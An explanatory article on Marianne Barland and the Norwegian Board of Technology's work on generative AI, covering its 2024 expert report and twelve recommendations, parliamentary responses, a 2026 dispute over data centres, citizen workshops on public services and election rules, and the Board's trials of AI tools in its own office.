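# Marianne Barland and the Norwegian Board of Technology's reports on generative AI

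## Marianne Barland's role at the Board and her public statements on AI

Marianne Barland is a project director at the Norwegian Board of Technology, or Teknologirådet, an independent public body that advises Norway's parliament (the Storting) and government on new technology. The Board does technology assessment, which means it studies a technology's likely effects on society to inform political decisions about it.

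Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, much of the Board's work has concerned generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code in response to instructions. The Board's largest product on the subject is a 2024 report with twelve recommendations for Norway. The Board has also held workshops where citizens drew up proposals, tried out AI tools in its own office, and published analyses of free expression, elections and superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the most capable humans. Barland works at the Board, but it is unclear which of the AI reports she led or wrote.

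### What carries Barland's name

The best-documented part of her published work is about method. With Danielle Bütschi, Edgaras Leichteris and Walter Peissl, she wrote the chapter "Doing Cross-European Technology Assessment" in a book about bringing technology assessment to more of Europe. She and Peissl also wrote about the subject in a journal article and in a conference volume published in Prague in 2014 as part of an EU-funded project on parliaments and civil society. The common theme is advisory bodies in several countries working on one question together instead of each answering it for its own parliament. These publications predate ChatGPT by years and give no indication of her views on generative AI.

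No op-ed, interview or hearing statement on AI appears under Barland's name in the Board's account of 2024 or in the argument about the Board that ran in the Norwegian technology press in autumn 2026. In its annual report for 2024, Teknologirådet (2025) counted 86 talks by the director and other staff. It listed talks by title, host and date but did not name the speakers, so Barland may have given some of them. The audiences that year included the Ministry of Education and Research, the central bank, the tax administration and a group of pensioners from the industrial company Hydro.

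The speakers whose names survive are Barland's colleagues. The programme published by the Austrian Academy of Sciences (OeAW) for a conference in Vienna in June 2025 lists a talk by Ellen Strålberg and the Board's director, Tore Tennøe, on good practice when technology assessors use AI themselves. Joakim Valevatn has also presented the Board's AI work. The Vienna talk drew on trials in the Board's own office, which staff had already discussed with sister institutions in Svalbard and Copenhagen in 2024, according to the Norwegian Board of Technology's *Artificial intelligence in technology assessment*. The trials eventually covered 35 tasks, according to the Board's *Artificial intelligence in knowledge work*.

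The positions on AI in the Board's reports are those of the Board or of the outside experts it appoints, so attributing them to Barland personally would be guesswork.

### A small body that picks its own subjects

The Storting initiated the Board's creation in 1999, and a royal decree of 17 November 2000 laid down its statutes. Under the statutes, the Board is to take a position on the problems and opportunities of new technology in every area of society, encourage public debate and propose measures. It may choose its own questions and methods, but should favour methods that bring the judgement of lay people directly into the assessment.

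The Board has 15 members, with backgrounds in technology, research, business and civic life. The government appoints them for four-year terms and can reappoint them once. Members of the Storting cannot serve, on the principle that "one should not give advice to oneself", as the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA) puts it. The members meet about five times a year and decide which projects to start. A secretariat in Oslo, which had eight permanent employees in 2024, runs the projects.

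The Board has a modest budget. In 2024 it reported income of NOK 13.1 million, including a grant of NOK 13.0 million from the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries. It spent NOK 14.9 million, more than two thirds of it on staff, and produced eight reports and held 13 meetings. The Board covered the deficit from its reserves, which fell from NOK 2.1 million to NOK 0.3 million. It attributed the deficit mainly to office maintenance and its EPTA presidency.

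The Research Council of Norway, not the ministry, supervises the Board's administration, and nobody outside the Board can order or veto a topic. Both arrangements support the Board's independence, which could be questioned because the government appoints its members, funds it and is among those it advises. The Board can propose a law or a budget item but has no power to decide, and the government and the Storting are free to ignore its proposals.

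The members chose two broad subjects for 2024 to 2027, generative AI and climate change. Under the strategy for generative AI, the Board is meant to watch for new regulation, promote uses of AI that benefit society, host discussions of the risks, and act as a "democracy lab" in which ordinary people take part.

### Generative AI and the rules around it

Most of the Board's AI reports are about language models. A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, and it writes by repeating that prediction, one small piece at a time. The same model can translate, summarise, draft a letter or write a computer program, so no one has to build a separate tool for each task.

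This generality caught the Board's attention. The Norwegian Board of Technology's *Generative artificial intelligence*, the page that introduced its project in 2023, compared the moment to the arrival of the iPhone, an advanced technology that was easy to use, good for almost anything and soon built into everything else. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months. The same generality worried the Board at the time, because language models are unpredictable and can produce convincing statements regardless of whether they are true, and any program built on such a model inherits the fault. Earlier information technology had mostly affected manual and rule-based work, but the Norwegian Board of Technology's *Generative artificial intelligence in Norway* points to knowledge workers and creative professions as those whose work would change this time.

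The EU AI Act, in force in the EU since 2024, regulates AI according to risk. It bans a few uses, places heavy demands on others, such as software that screens job applicants, and leaves a great many alone. Norwegian politicians care what the Act contains because Norway, though outside the EU, adopts much of its market law through the European Economic Area.

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised scheme in which an organisation can test an AI system with guidance from the authorities. It is meant to uncover legal problems before the system is released to the public. The Norwegian Data Protection Authority began building one for AI and privacy in 2020.

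### From project to advice

The generative AI project followed the Board's usual process. The Board appointed an expert group of outside specialists, which first met in March 2023. According to Teknologirådet, such a group works on a project from start to finish, helping to design it, weighing opportunities against problems and proposing measures. The group normally includes at least one Board member. The report came out on 30 May 2024 at an open online meeting, where a state secretary from the digitalisation ministry and three members of the Storting joined two of the experts. The staff then presented it to public agencies and to the Socialist Left Party's group in the Storting, and took part in a round table with the digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung.

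Other projects rely less on specialists. The Norwegian Board of Technology lists citizens' panels, consensus conferences, scenario workshops and open hearings among its methods. The Board's advice is supposed to be concrete whatever the method. In a 2021 interview with the Rathenau Instituut, the Board's Dutch counterpart, Tennøe said he wants the advice to specify who does what, who takes the lead and what the consequences should be. He has been director since 2001, so this is presumably the Board's usual practice.

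The Board also has regular contact with members of the Storting through Teknogruppa, the parliament's cross-party technology group. Members interested in technology founded the group in 2014 because new technology kept shaping their politics, but discussion of it tended to come late. As the group's permanent secretariat, the Board suggests topics and helps to run the meetings, some of which are closed and some open to anyone online. The group met four times in 2024. The January meeting covered the Board's yearly list of technology trends, and the other three were about AI: copyright in March, the AI Act in May and election influence in December.

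The December session grew out of one of the trends presented in January, that half the world's population would vote in a year when generative AI could mass-produce credible fakes. Within twelve months, the Board had also produced a short report on the subject, held a citizen workshop and published an op-ed in the business daily *Dagens Næringsliv*. The Board has an office of eight and chose the subject itself, which evidently helped it move fast.

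The year's biggest event was an international meeting on AI and democracy on 21 October 2024. The Board and the Storting's presidency brought together representatives of 27 parliaments, including 41 parliamentarians. The Board led the joint report for the meeting and wrote the analysis of contributions from 18 other EPTA members.

It is much harder to tell whether any of this changes policy. The Board acknowledges that long-term effects are difficult to measure and that political decisions always have many sources. In one example from outside AI, the Board had been writing about the crypto economy since 2022, including the electricity that mining uses, and in May 2024 the Storting asked the government to study a ban on mining. The timing is consistent with the Board having influenced that request but does not prove it. The Board's conclusion that it met its goals for 2024 is a self-assessment.

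### The 2026 dispute over the Board's existence

In autumn 2026 an outside critic gave a far harsher verdict in a dispute over data centres, the buildings full of servers on which generative AI runs. The Board had set up an expert group on data centres in September 2025, with Tanvi Riise and Tonje Nerby as project leaders; Barland is not among those named. The group's six members included the Board's chair, Sverre Gotaas, who runs an industrial park. When the work began, the Board's *Datasentre i Norge* put data centres at about two per cent of Norway's electricity use and cited a consultancy's estimate that their consumption could grow fivefold by 2030. They already held 40 per cent of the reserved capacity in the grid.

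According to the report, published in early October 2026, data centres had in recent years created much less value per unit of electricity than traditional power-intensive industry. Arild Haraldsen (2026), in *Teknologirådets rapport gir ikke grunnlag for datasenterstopp*, interprets the report as a criticism of Norway's data centre strategy, not of data centres themselves, and argues that it gives no grounds for halting construction.

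In *Teknologirådet bør legges ned*, published on the technology news site Digi on 26 October, Stein Jacob Frisch (2026) argued that the Board should be closed. He objected that it had used figures for 2023 two weeks before Statistics Norway released those for 2024. In the new figures, value creation from data centres was 41 per cent higher and just below that of power-intensive industry. He argued that this removed the whole basis for the Board's main conclusion. He added that power-intensive industry depends on subsidised power, and that the Board had dismissed suppliers that will keep growing because data centres replace their servers every three to five years. He was not troubled by foreign ownership either, since foreign investors provided 92 per cent of Norsk Hydro's starting capital in 1905. Finally, he criticised the Board's record, citing its optimism about hydrogen in 2021 and batteries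 in 2022.

Tore Tennøe replied four days later in *Norge trenger teknologiråd* (2026). He pointed out that Frisch is a partner in a PR firm and, by his own account, has been close to the data centre business for eight years. Tennøe answered that other industry's lead had shrunk but not vanished, and that value per unit of electricity was one measure among several. The report also looked at lasting jobs, surplus heat, land and water, and national control, in a sector where foreign owners hold 90 per cent of capacity. His main complaint was that projects get grid access according to how mature they are, which favours data centres because their owners have capital and can build quickly. Data centres now had more than half of the capacity reserved up to 2035. He argued that Norway therefore needs criteria for what benefits society. As for 1905, he recalled that the Storting had responded to foreign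 purchases of waterfalls with licensing laws that allowed the capital in on conditions. The expert group was to propose its own way of setting priorities before the end of 2026.

The two men hardly disagree about the number. Both put data centres slightly behind in 2024, so Frisch goes too far in saying that the conclusion has lost its basis. But a gap that can nearly close in one year is weak evidence, and Tennøe's case is stronger without it. If grid capacity is scarce and goes to whoever is ready first, criteria are still needed whichever industry is ahead.

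Tennøe did not answer the points about subsidised power, replacement work for suppliers, or hydrogen and batteries. The point about hydrogen and batteries matters most to a demand for closure, because it concerns the Norwegian Board of Technology's judgement over time. But two forecasts are a small sample from a body more than 25 years old, and Frisch did not compare either with what followed. An older evaluation rated the Board highly on capacity, competence and quality, though such general ratings do not show whether its forecasts were accurate.

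## The 2024 expert report and its twelve recommendations

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Norway*, by the Board's expert group, makes twelve recommendations under three aims: stimulating useful innovation, building Norwegian infrastructure for AI, and strengthening digital resilience. Ellen Strålberg of the Board explained the group's approach in a podcast from Digitaliseringsrådet, a council that advises public managers on digital projects. Most of the technology comes from large American companies and most of the law from the EU, so the group looked for what a small country like Norway could still decide for itself.

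### The experts and their diagnosis

The Board invited seven people to join the group, which worked from March 2023 until the report's launch in May 2024. The Board names only six of them in its annual report. Cathrine Pihl Lyngstad headed the data section at NAV, the welfare administration, and Daniel Kohn was commercial director of the software company Simplifai. Michael Riegler came from the research institute SimulaMet, and Jon Atle Gulla was director of NorwAI, a research centre for AI. The other two were Mona Naomi Lintvedt, a doctoral fellow in law, and Einar Duenger Bøhn, a professor of philosophy.

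A group like this can establish where a rule is missing, which authority is best placed to fill the gap, and what looks workable to people who run such systems. It cannot measure how many jobs will change or show that a proposed scheme would succeed. Agreement among the seven people the Board selected is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because a different seven might have agreed on something else. Gulla's centre was training Norwegian language models and released them in the same month that the group recommended national investment in such models. He knew the subject better than almost anyone, but he also had an interest in that recommendation. None of the six worked in journalism, elections or national security, the subjects of most of the recommendations on resilience.

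The group first considered generative AI's effects on work. The technology can replace some jobs and automate tasks, but it can also complement what employees know. Teknologirådet concedes that the effects on working life are hard to measure. Slides by the Board's director, Tennøe, in *Generativ kunstig intelligens og offentlig sektor* include figures from the consultancy BCG of 25 per cent faster work and 40 per cent higher quality. Those figures describe consultants doing set tasks, so they are a poor guide to what a welfare caseworker would gain.

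The group also worried about the power of the largest technology companies. Generative AI takes so many resources to develop, and its developers disclose so little, that these companies hold most of the knowledge of how it works and decide how it should function. This is awkward for a public body, which has to give reasons for its decisions. Tennøe added that historical data from other countries can lead a model to discriminate in Norway. The group also pointed out that convincing fake sound, images and video had become much easier to make, which makes more advanced fraud, abuse and disinformation possible.

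None of the twelve recommendations is about schools, retraining or the labour market, even though the effect on knowledge workers was one of the group's main reasons for taking the technology seriously. Teknologirådet had also listed schools and the jobs that AI would affect among the project's topics when it began.

### Supervision, a sandbox and someone to ask

The first three recommendations concern how Norway should apply the EU AI Act and help public bodies use AI. According to Teknologirådet, the group wanted existing regulators to enforce the Act, each in its own field, with one strong coordinator to support them. These regulators understand their fields, such as health or finance, but few can afford their own machine learning specialists. The coordinator would lend them expertise and technical resources as needed. The arrangement is weakest where a single system falls under several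 regulators, because a coordinator whose task is to assist has no obvious way to settle a disagreement between them.

The second recommendation was a national sandbox under the Directorate for Digitalisation. The Act requires regulatory sandboxes anyway, so the group added only the choice of host and a wider mandate, under which the sandbox should also serve as an "AI incubator" for public administration. Strålberg described the incubator as a place to look for solutions that several agencies could share. This mandate goes well beyond that of the Data Protection Authority's privacy sandbox.

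Third, the group wanted a "problem-solver", a network where public bodies could continuously work together to resolve their doubts about generative AI. It would belong under Skate, a forum where leaders of public bodies coordinate digital services. Strålberg told Digitaliseringsrådet that many managers were undecided and terrified of making a mistake. She thought this uncertainty mattered at least as much as a lack of skills.

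An invented case shows how the three proposals fit together. Suppose a municipality wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about benefits. A woman asks whether her savings rule out financial assistance. The chatbot wrongly tells her they do, and she never applies. Since the municipality has made no decision, she has nothing to appeal, and nobody at the town hall learns of the mistake.

Supervision would depend on what the chatbot does. If it only gives information, the AI Act mainly requires the municipality to tell residents they are talking to a machine. If it also assesses who qualifies for a benefit, it counts as high-risk and must meet strict requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight. Under the group's model, the authority that already supervises municipal social services would probably take the lead. The Data Protection Authority would oversee the use of personal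 data, and the coordinator could supply specialists to examine the system.

The municipality could test the chatbot in the sandbox before residents relied on it, for example by asking it several hundred made-up questions and having caseworkers mark the answers. If ten other municipalities wanted a similar chatbot, the incubator could help them build one together. The municipality would turn to the network under Skate for advice. Strålberg used a citizen chatbot as her own example of what such a meeting place could discuss, including how good the chatbot has to be and how much risk is acceptable. Kristine Aasen of the Brønnøysund Register Centre, which runs national registers, said in the same podcast that others may accept answers that are 70 per cent accurate but that the public sector cannot yet do so. The recommendations contain no threshold, so the network would have to work one out.

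### Norwegian data, computing power and language models

Four recommendations cover what a country needs for its own language models. First, the group wanted the National Library to have a mandate to make high-quality Norwegian data available for training and to compensate the rights holders. It did not want the data to be free for all, because it thought Norway should manage such material strategically. Second, it wanted Norway to treat computing power as a national infrastructure investment, with more powerful supercomputers in the country. Third, the state should develop and run Norwegian language models as a shared service. Fourth, a research institution should draw up quality criteria to help people choose a model.

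Strålberg argued for the shared service on the grounds that some public bodies need models that master the varieties of written Norwegian and understand Norwegian society, though she did not think every task required one. Her argument is strongest where a foreign model's mistakes would be hard to notice, such as when its explanation of a Norwegian benefit rule is fluent but relies on assumptions from another country's welfare system.

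Experience since then supports a narrower version of the proposal. Gulla writes in *Large Language Models in 2025 and Beyond* that organisations across Norway tested NorwAI's models and were generally positive, but several commented that the models could not generally replace the large international ones. He replied that this had never been the intention. His centre has since begun to move from training general models from scratch to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on material from one field. NorwAI's *A new NorLLM roadmap* gives construction projects as one example. If the country's leading developer sees more use in adapting models than in building general ones, the recommendation on quality criteria becomes more important, because public bodies need to know when a Norwegian model is better.

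### Resilience against fakes and manipulation

The last five recommendations deal with harm. The group wanted guidelines for labelling AI-generated content and cross-party rules for using generative AI in election campaigns, ready before the 2025 parliamentary election. It wanted more fact-checking, either through a stronger Faktisk.no, the non-profit fact-checking organisation, or through a new independent centre for verifying sources. It also proposed a "psychological defence", a national function to identify and advise on foreign disinformation campaigns. Finally, it recommended strengthening Norway's capacity to analyse threats from AI and developing Norwegian positions on global AI governance.

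These proposals are less detailed than those on supervision. Labelling, for instance, depends on people following the rules, and a fraudster will leave the label off. Fact-checking and the psychological defence are meant to counter some of the false content that labelling misses, but both respond after someone has spread it.

### The proposals before the Storting

While the group was at work, the Storting was considering a proposal by Torgeir Knag Fylkesnes and Marian Hussein of the Socialist Left Party for an immediate moratorium on new commercial AI tools in the public sector. The moratorium would last until there were rules for the different areas of use. They also wanted to require companies to have a licence to collect and use public or personal data, and they asked the government for a white paper on AI.

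The responses appear in Stortinget's *Innst. 152 S (2023–2024)*, the justice committee's recommendation of 12 December 2023. The minister responsible for digitalisation replied that Norway already had technology-neutral laws that apply to AI, including those on privacy and discrimination, and that a halt would be very unfortunate. On licences, Norway had required advance approval for some uses of personal data until 2018 and had abolished the system with broad support. Members from the Conservatives, the Progress Party and the Liberals called a moratorium irresponsible. They pointed to the hospital in Drammen, where AI detects fractures within minutes, and to 135 AI projects in the public sector. But public bodies already had most of these systems, and the proposal was to halt new ones. The better objection is that hospitals without such a system would have had to wait for one.

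The committee's Socialist Left member, Andreas Sjalg Unneland, dropped the call for an immediate halt and asked instead for rules before any large-scale rollout of commercial AI. He also asked for public registers of the algorithms that agencies use, as in Amsterdam and Helsinki. The other five parties on the committee advised the Storting to reject the original motion. They held 141 of the 169 seats, so the moratorium had no realistic chance in the full chamber.

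The moratorium and the group's advice both respond to public bodies buying AI before anyone had settled the rules. The municipality in the illustration would have had to shelve its chatbot under the moratorium, but the group's advice would let it test the chatbot under supervision and learn something in the meantime. However, a sandbox protects only the residents of municipalities that choose to use it. Nothing in the twelve recommendations would stop a less careful municipality from buying a chatbot and putting it straight on its website.

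The Conservatives' proposals were much closer to the group's recommendations. In a motion with 20 proposals, which the local government committee dealt with in Stortinget's *Innst. 228 S (2023–2024)*, they called for regulatory sandboxes, better cooperation between regulators and Nordic work on language models. They also covered subjects missing from the group's recommendations, including national guidelines for AI in schools and more further education. The governing Labour and Centre parties supported none of the 20, saying the government was already dealing with them in its work on a digitalisation strategy.

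One of the Conservatives' proposals was for an independent AI council modelled on the Biotechnology Advisory Board. The council might in time become a supervisory body for algorithms. The Socialist Left and Red parties considered it unnecessary because Norway already had the Board of Technology, which in their view did a good job of keeping the Storting informed. Together with Labour and the Centre Party, they had 97 seats, enough to stop the proposal.

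### What Norway had done by late 2026

Norway still had no AI law. The government sent a draft out for consultation in summer 2025 and planned for the law to take effect in late summer 2026, but it was delayed. In Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026), then digitalisation minister Karianne Tung said that the government would consult on further changes in the autumn, following the EU's simplification of its rules. She hoped to present a bill in spring 2027, but that depended on negotiations with the EU over how to bring the EU's AI Act into the European Economic Area agreement.

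Since 2 August 2026, organisations in the EU have had to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and to label deepfakes. Because of the delay, these duties do not apply in Norway, although Norwegian companies must follow them if their systems are for use in the EU. Tung stressed that privacy, criminal and copyright law still applied. Her successor, Torgeir Micaelsen, emphasised AI's negative sides and the need for clear limits when he took office, according to Digi.no's *Micaelsen tar over Digitaliseringsdepartementet*.

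The government picked Nkom, the communications authority, as coordinator. This follows the structure the group recommended, but neither Nkom nor the sector regulators have an AI Act to enforce until the law is in place. It is therefore too early to judge whether Nkom will be the "strong" coordinator the group had in mind.

The group wanted the sandbox and incubator placed in the Directorate for Digitalisation. The directorate now houses KI Norge, a new body meant to speed up the use of AI in the public and private sectors. Kragh (2026) reported in June, in *DIG-partner with new body to promote fast and ethical AI-use*, that Hans Christian Holte heads it. KI Norge shares much of the proposed incubator's purpose, but it also serves private companies, whereas the incubator was meant for public administration.

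The government moved sooner on infrastructure. According to Helsedirektoratet's *Kapittel 6 Recommendations*, its digitalisation strategy of September 2024 promised foundation models based on Norwegian and Sami languages and conditions. The government also promised to investigate how text from public bodies could help train them. The 2025 budget included NOK 40 million for such models and an extra NOK 20 million for Sigma2, which provides computing power. The Research Council then proposed a new national model for developing, running and sharing computing power, at an expected cost of NOK 3.6 billion, 180 times the increase for Sigma2.

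In 2026 the Storting also passed a law on how public bodies share data with outsiders for reuse. The law is meant to promote innovation and openness, according to Rikardsen and Gjersem (2026) in *Nytt rammeverk for tilgjengeliggjøring og viderebruk av offentlige data*. This aim only partly overlaps with the group's advice, which was about paying rights holders and controlling access to valuable Norwegian text.

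Much of the advice has become policy, at least in part, but it is unclear how much of this the group caused. Teknologirådet describes the strategy's investment in AI infrastructure as largely in line with the report, and notes that both the strategy and the Research Council's study refer to the report, which shows that officials knew of it. Norway would probably have ended up with some kind of sandbox and coordinator even without the group, since the EU requires sandboxes, the Conservatives had asked for them half a year before the report came out, and the government had begun its strategy in 2023.

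The strongest evidence that the report influenced policy concerns the National Library. The group had proposed that the Library prepare training data, negotiate with rights holders and develop models itself where appropriate. Within months, the government funded an AI unit at the Library for 2025 with very nearly those tasks, though the Library may have been asking for the same thing. The Board also claims some credit for the political parties' later agreement on deepfakes in election campaigns, which grew partly out of its work with citizens.

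### How far public bodies have come

The group assumed that public bodies were hesitant and needed help, and surveys from outside the Board largely support this. For its 2024 audit of AI in the state, the National Audit Office surveyed 200 state agencies. Strålberg said on the Digitaliseringsrådet podcast that about half had begun to use AI to some extent, but she thought the real share was lower because the auditors had defined AI very broadly. Another survey, *IT i praksis*, put the figure at about 36 per cent for state agencies and lower for municipalities.

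The digitalisation ministry also commissioned a study of generative AI in state agencies from Rambøll Management Consulting and Comte Bureau. *Kunnskapsgrunnlag om generativ KI i statlige virksomheter* examines whether and how agencies use the technology, how they organise that use, and what effects it may have. It also gives recommendations for the ministry and for state employers. The study discusses presumed effects and does not measure what agencies have gained.

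Dingsør and Lystad (2026), in *Regjeringen må nå gå fra KI-ambisjon til handling*, argued that Norwegian organisations have enough ambition but struggle to move from pilot projects to large-scale use, and that many remain unsure about rules, responsibility and risk. They represent Virke, an employers' organisation whose members include consultancies, so they have an interest in faster adoption. They welcomed the government's proposed AI package of more than NOK 120 million, which includes money for KI Norge, safe adoption in the public sector and a public health chatbot. The chatbot will raise the municipality's questions nationally, quite possibly before Norway has an AI law.

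## What citizens said and what the Board's own trials found

The Board also asked members of the public what uses of AI they would accept from public bodies, which the specialists who worked on the 2024 report could not judge. According to the Board, a panel of 29 citizens took part in two workshops in its "democracy lab" for AI, one about election campaigns on 5 September 2024 and one about public services on 28 November 2024.

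### Three imagined public services

The Norwegian Board of Technology selected the 26 participants in the November workshop at random, according to its *Citizen Workshop*. They were presumably the same panel with three people missing. The Board published the results in June 2025.

Staff wrote three stories about possible future services: a digital companion for pregnant women, a personalised AI psychologist, and predictive interventions for young people, which use data to identify those who may need help before anything has gone wrong. The participants discussed the stories in five groups, each with a moderator from the Board, and everyone answered a survey on several of the issues the stories raised.

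The participants were positive on the whole. None of their eight pieces of advice to the authorities would keep AI out of a service altogether. Two encourage the authorities to use AI to simplify services and to let municipalities work together on shared solutions. The other six are conditions, including strong data security and privacy, and equal access for everyone. The participants thought AI could supplement professionals but not always replace them. They wanted the authorities to start where the consequences are small, be cautious with predictive analytics, and use whatever resources AI frees up to improve services.

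"Not always" is vague. An AI psychologist that someone talks to while waiting for an appointment supplements the health service, but one that decides who gets an appointment takes over part of a professional's job. Following the advice to start small, the municipality with the benefits chatbot could begin with questions about opening hours and application forms, and add questions about who qualifies later.

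Prediction was the only technique the participants singled out for caution. An invented example shows why that is reasonable. Suppose a municipality has 1,000 teenagers, of whom 50 will get into serious trouble, and a system correctly flags 40 of the 50 but wrongly flags one in ten of the others. Of the 135 teenagers it flags, 95, or about 70 per cent, would not have got into serious trouble. These mistakes do little harm if the municipality offers everyone flagged a summer job, but they could do a lot if it sends child welfare officers to their homes.

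The condition about freed-up resources is addressed to politicians. The government wants a smarter public sector because tasks are growing and resources are limited, so the authorities may need the savings just to keep services at their current quality. Residents would then see no improvement even if the AI worked as intended, and they would struggle to find out where the money went.

### Reasons and percentages

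A group of 26 is too small to show how common a view is. If 18 of them had said in the survey that they would use an AI psychologist, the share among all Norwegians could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 83 per cent, even with a perfect random sample. The sample is unlikely to be perfect, because the organiser can only randomise the invitations, and people interested in the subject are more likely to accept. The participants had also discussed AI for some time before giving their advice, and most had probably attended the election workshop too. Their answers are therefore better evidence of what people might think after considering the matter than of what Norwegians thought in November 2024.

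The workshop is more useful as a source of arguments. Equal access is worth a minister's attention even if only one participant thought of it, because the minister can assess the argument without knowing how many people agree with it.

The advice on shared municipal solutions is close to the expert group's proposal for an AI incubator. This gives the incubator some support, but the support isn't fully independent because Board staff also wrote the stories and led the discussions. A dialogue run by different organisers in England a year later produced much the same answers, which is better evidence that the Board's moderators did not simply steer the groups. In ai@cam's *Public dialogue on AI in local government*, 95 residents of Cambridgeshire discussed the subject in November 2025. They were cautiously optimistic, wanted AI to improve people's lives and not mainly to cut costs, and expected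 it to take over routine tasks so that staff could concentrate on empathy and judgement.

### Rules for the 2025 election campaign

The September workshop dealt with a question in which politicians had a stake of their own. The expert group had recommended that the parties agree on rules for AI in election campaigns, and the Board repeated the call in a *Dagens Næringsliv* op-ed whose title translates as "The parties should make rules for the AI election campaign". The Board lists the op-ed without saying who signed it. It says the recommendation and the op-ed led the Liberal Party to start work on such rules.

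At the workshop, the Board asked the panel how they felt about AI in politics. The participants then proposed how politicians should use the technology and what they should not do with it. Parties that write their own rules may want to keep whatever helps them win, so it made sense to ask the people they are trying to persuade. The Board presented the results to the Liberals' group in the Storting on 19 November. That month the parties agreed not to produce, use or spread deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos.

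This covers only part of what the panel had discussed. A party could keep such a promise and still have a language model write each voter a different letter that plays on that person's worries, because the letters would contain no deepfakes.

The agreement lasted until the campaign, at least formally. In July 2025, ODIHR (2025), the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, reported that all parliamentary parties had signed a code of conduct against deepfakes and disinformation. After the election, ODIHR (2026) described it as a pledge by all nine parties not to use deepfakes or AI-manipulated content. The difference could matter in a dispute. The first description covers a false claim about an opponent's tax policy even if no AI was involved, while the second might cover a retouched photograph of a party leader that isn't disinformation.

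Norwegian law does not regulate online campaigning. ODIHR noted that trade unions, youth organisations, other associations and influencers played a significant role in the campaign alongside the parties. Several parties had trouble getting social media platforms to deal with anonymous or misleading content, because the platforms answered late or inadequately. The observers noted no significant foreign interference during the campaign, which is reassuring but does not show whether the Norwegian parties kept their promise.

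By mid-2024, most parties in the Danish parliament had made a similar agreement, as Hofverberg reported in *Denmark* (2024). It set rules for deepfakes and required the parties concerned to raise any suspected breach directly with each other first. They also planned to add a general code for responsible use of AI in politics to a gentleman's agreement on fake news dating from the 2019 election. The remedy for breaches is mild, and it is slow for the last week of a campaign, when a fake could do the most damage.

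The Danish example also makes the Board's influence harder to judge. The evidence is better here than for most of its advice, since the Board can point to a party that took up the idea and to a meeting with that party's members. But Norwegian politicians also had Denmark as a model, and the government was already working on the subject. According to the Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and Elections' *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Elections* (2025), the local government ministry appointed this separate group on 6 June 2024, only a week after the Board launched its own report. The ministry must therefore have begun planning earlier. The Board may still have influenced the decision, because its staff had given the ministry a talk on disinformation, AI and elections in March. They also addressed the new group in August.

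### What happened in the elections of 2024

In January 2024, the Norwegian Board of Technology warned about mass-produced fakes. Its later review of that year's elections, *Artificial intelligence in the super election year of 2024*, was less alarming. AI's effect on the elections is hard to determine, according to the review, but a common conclusion is that AI did not decide them. There were no signs that it had significantly influenced the elections in the EU, India or Taiwan.

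The Board reported a different kind of effect in the United States. According to the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, AI-generated disinformation had probably been polarising there. Opinion polls suggested that false claims had affected how people saw the candidates, mostly by confirming what they already believed. The polls are weak evidence that the claims had this effect, because voters who distrust a candidate are already more likely to believe a fake about that candidate, and might have believed an ordinary rumour just as readily.

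The review weakens the argument that Norway needed rules because deepfakes decide elections. It does not weaken the more modest argument that the tools are improving fast and that an honest party gives up very little by promising not to use fakes. Other countries had gone further than promises, and the Norwegian Board of Technology lists labelling of AI and political advertising in the EU, and measures against foreign interference in Taiwan, the United States, Britain, Sweden and the EU.

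### Thirty-five tasks in the Board's own office

The workshop participants judged services that had not been built, while the Norwegian Board of Technology tested real tools in its own office. It wanted to know the technology at first hand and to find out whether AI could help with its work. The Board says its staff tried assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini throughout a project, from spotting trends and choosing a method, through literature studies and involving experts and citizens, to producing reports, talks and social media posts.

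The first trials, in 2024, included transcribing interviews, summarising research and making illustrations. Systematic testing followed in spring 2025. Staff logged how they used the tools and what they experienced, and analysed the logs. As well as automation, they considered whether AI could support critical thinking, new ideas and learning.

The Norwegian Board of Technology's study ended in autumn 2025 and covered 35 tasks, including mapping experts and stakeholders, horizon scanning (a broad search for early signs of change), scenario development and virtual expert groups. Project managers reported what effect they thought AI had had. The Board assessed the use of AI by reliability, relevance and legitimacy, and also looked at time use.

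The Board found AI most useful as a sparring partner early in a project and for well-defined jobs such as summaries, translation and meeting notes. It had less effect on productivity, relevance and overall quality than the Board had expected, and far less than the consultancy figures in Tennøe's slides suggested.

A likely explanation is that some kinds of output take longer to check than others. A bad idea at the start of a project does no harm, because the project manager drops it. A summary is fairly easy to compare with the original. But if a model writes three pages on Norwegian energy policy for a report to the Storting, someone has to verify every claim, which can take as long as writing the pages.

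### A virtual expert group, step by step

Virtual expert groups are the most interesting of the cases, because they imitate the Board's main way of working. In such a group, a language model plays several specialists. For the municipality's chatbot, the user first decides which kinds of knowledge the question requires, and might choose a data protection lawyer, a social worker and a municipal finance director. The user then describes each role to the model, gives all three the same background material and asks each to name the greatest risk. In the next round, each "expert" responds to the other two. Finally, a person goes through the answers, checks the facts and decides which points to include in the project.

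The exercise takes minutes and may well turn up an objection that the project manager had missed. Its weakness is that one model writes all the parts, so if the model is wrong about how Norwegian municipalities handle social assistance, the lawyer, the social worker and the finance director may all make the same mistake, and their agreement would mean very little. The simulated social worker also can't mention something that happened at the office last week. In the Board's real expert group, Cathrine Pihl Lyngstad could draw on experience from inside NAV and be held accountable for what she said.

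Jahnel, Nentwich and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Policy-Oriented Technology Assessment*, discuss a related technique, in which a model creates "personas", fictitious people who represent typical groups. They think this could help generate ideas, but point out that nobody can reproduce a model's output exactly. A virtual group might therefore give different advice if asked again, which is fine for brainstorming but a problem if the advice is used in a report.

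### The Austrian and German view

Jahnel and colleagues, who work at institutes in Austria and Germany, set out what AI might do for technology assessment when hardly anyone had studied concrete uses in the field, and the Board then studied 35 such uses. Both used nearly the same criteria: credibility, salience (whether advice is useful to politicians and arrives in time) and legitimacy. But Jahnel and colleagues treat efficiency as part of salience, while the Board considered time use separately. The Board's choice is helpful because a tool can save hours without making the advice any more useful to the Storting.

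Jahnel and colleagues were more hopeful about research tasks, such as searching large amounts of literature and analysing documents. The Board's experience supports what they wrote about summaries but gives less reason to expect a large gain overall. They were, however, too pessimistic in saying that one should not expect language models to solve problems logically. The Board's own list of trends for 2025 already included models that reason before they answer.

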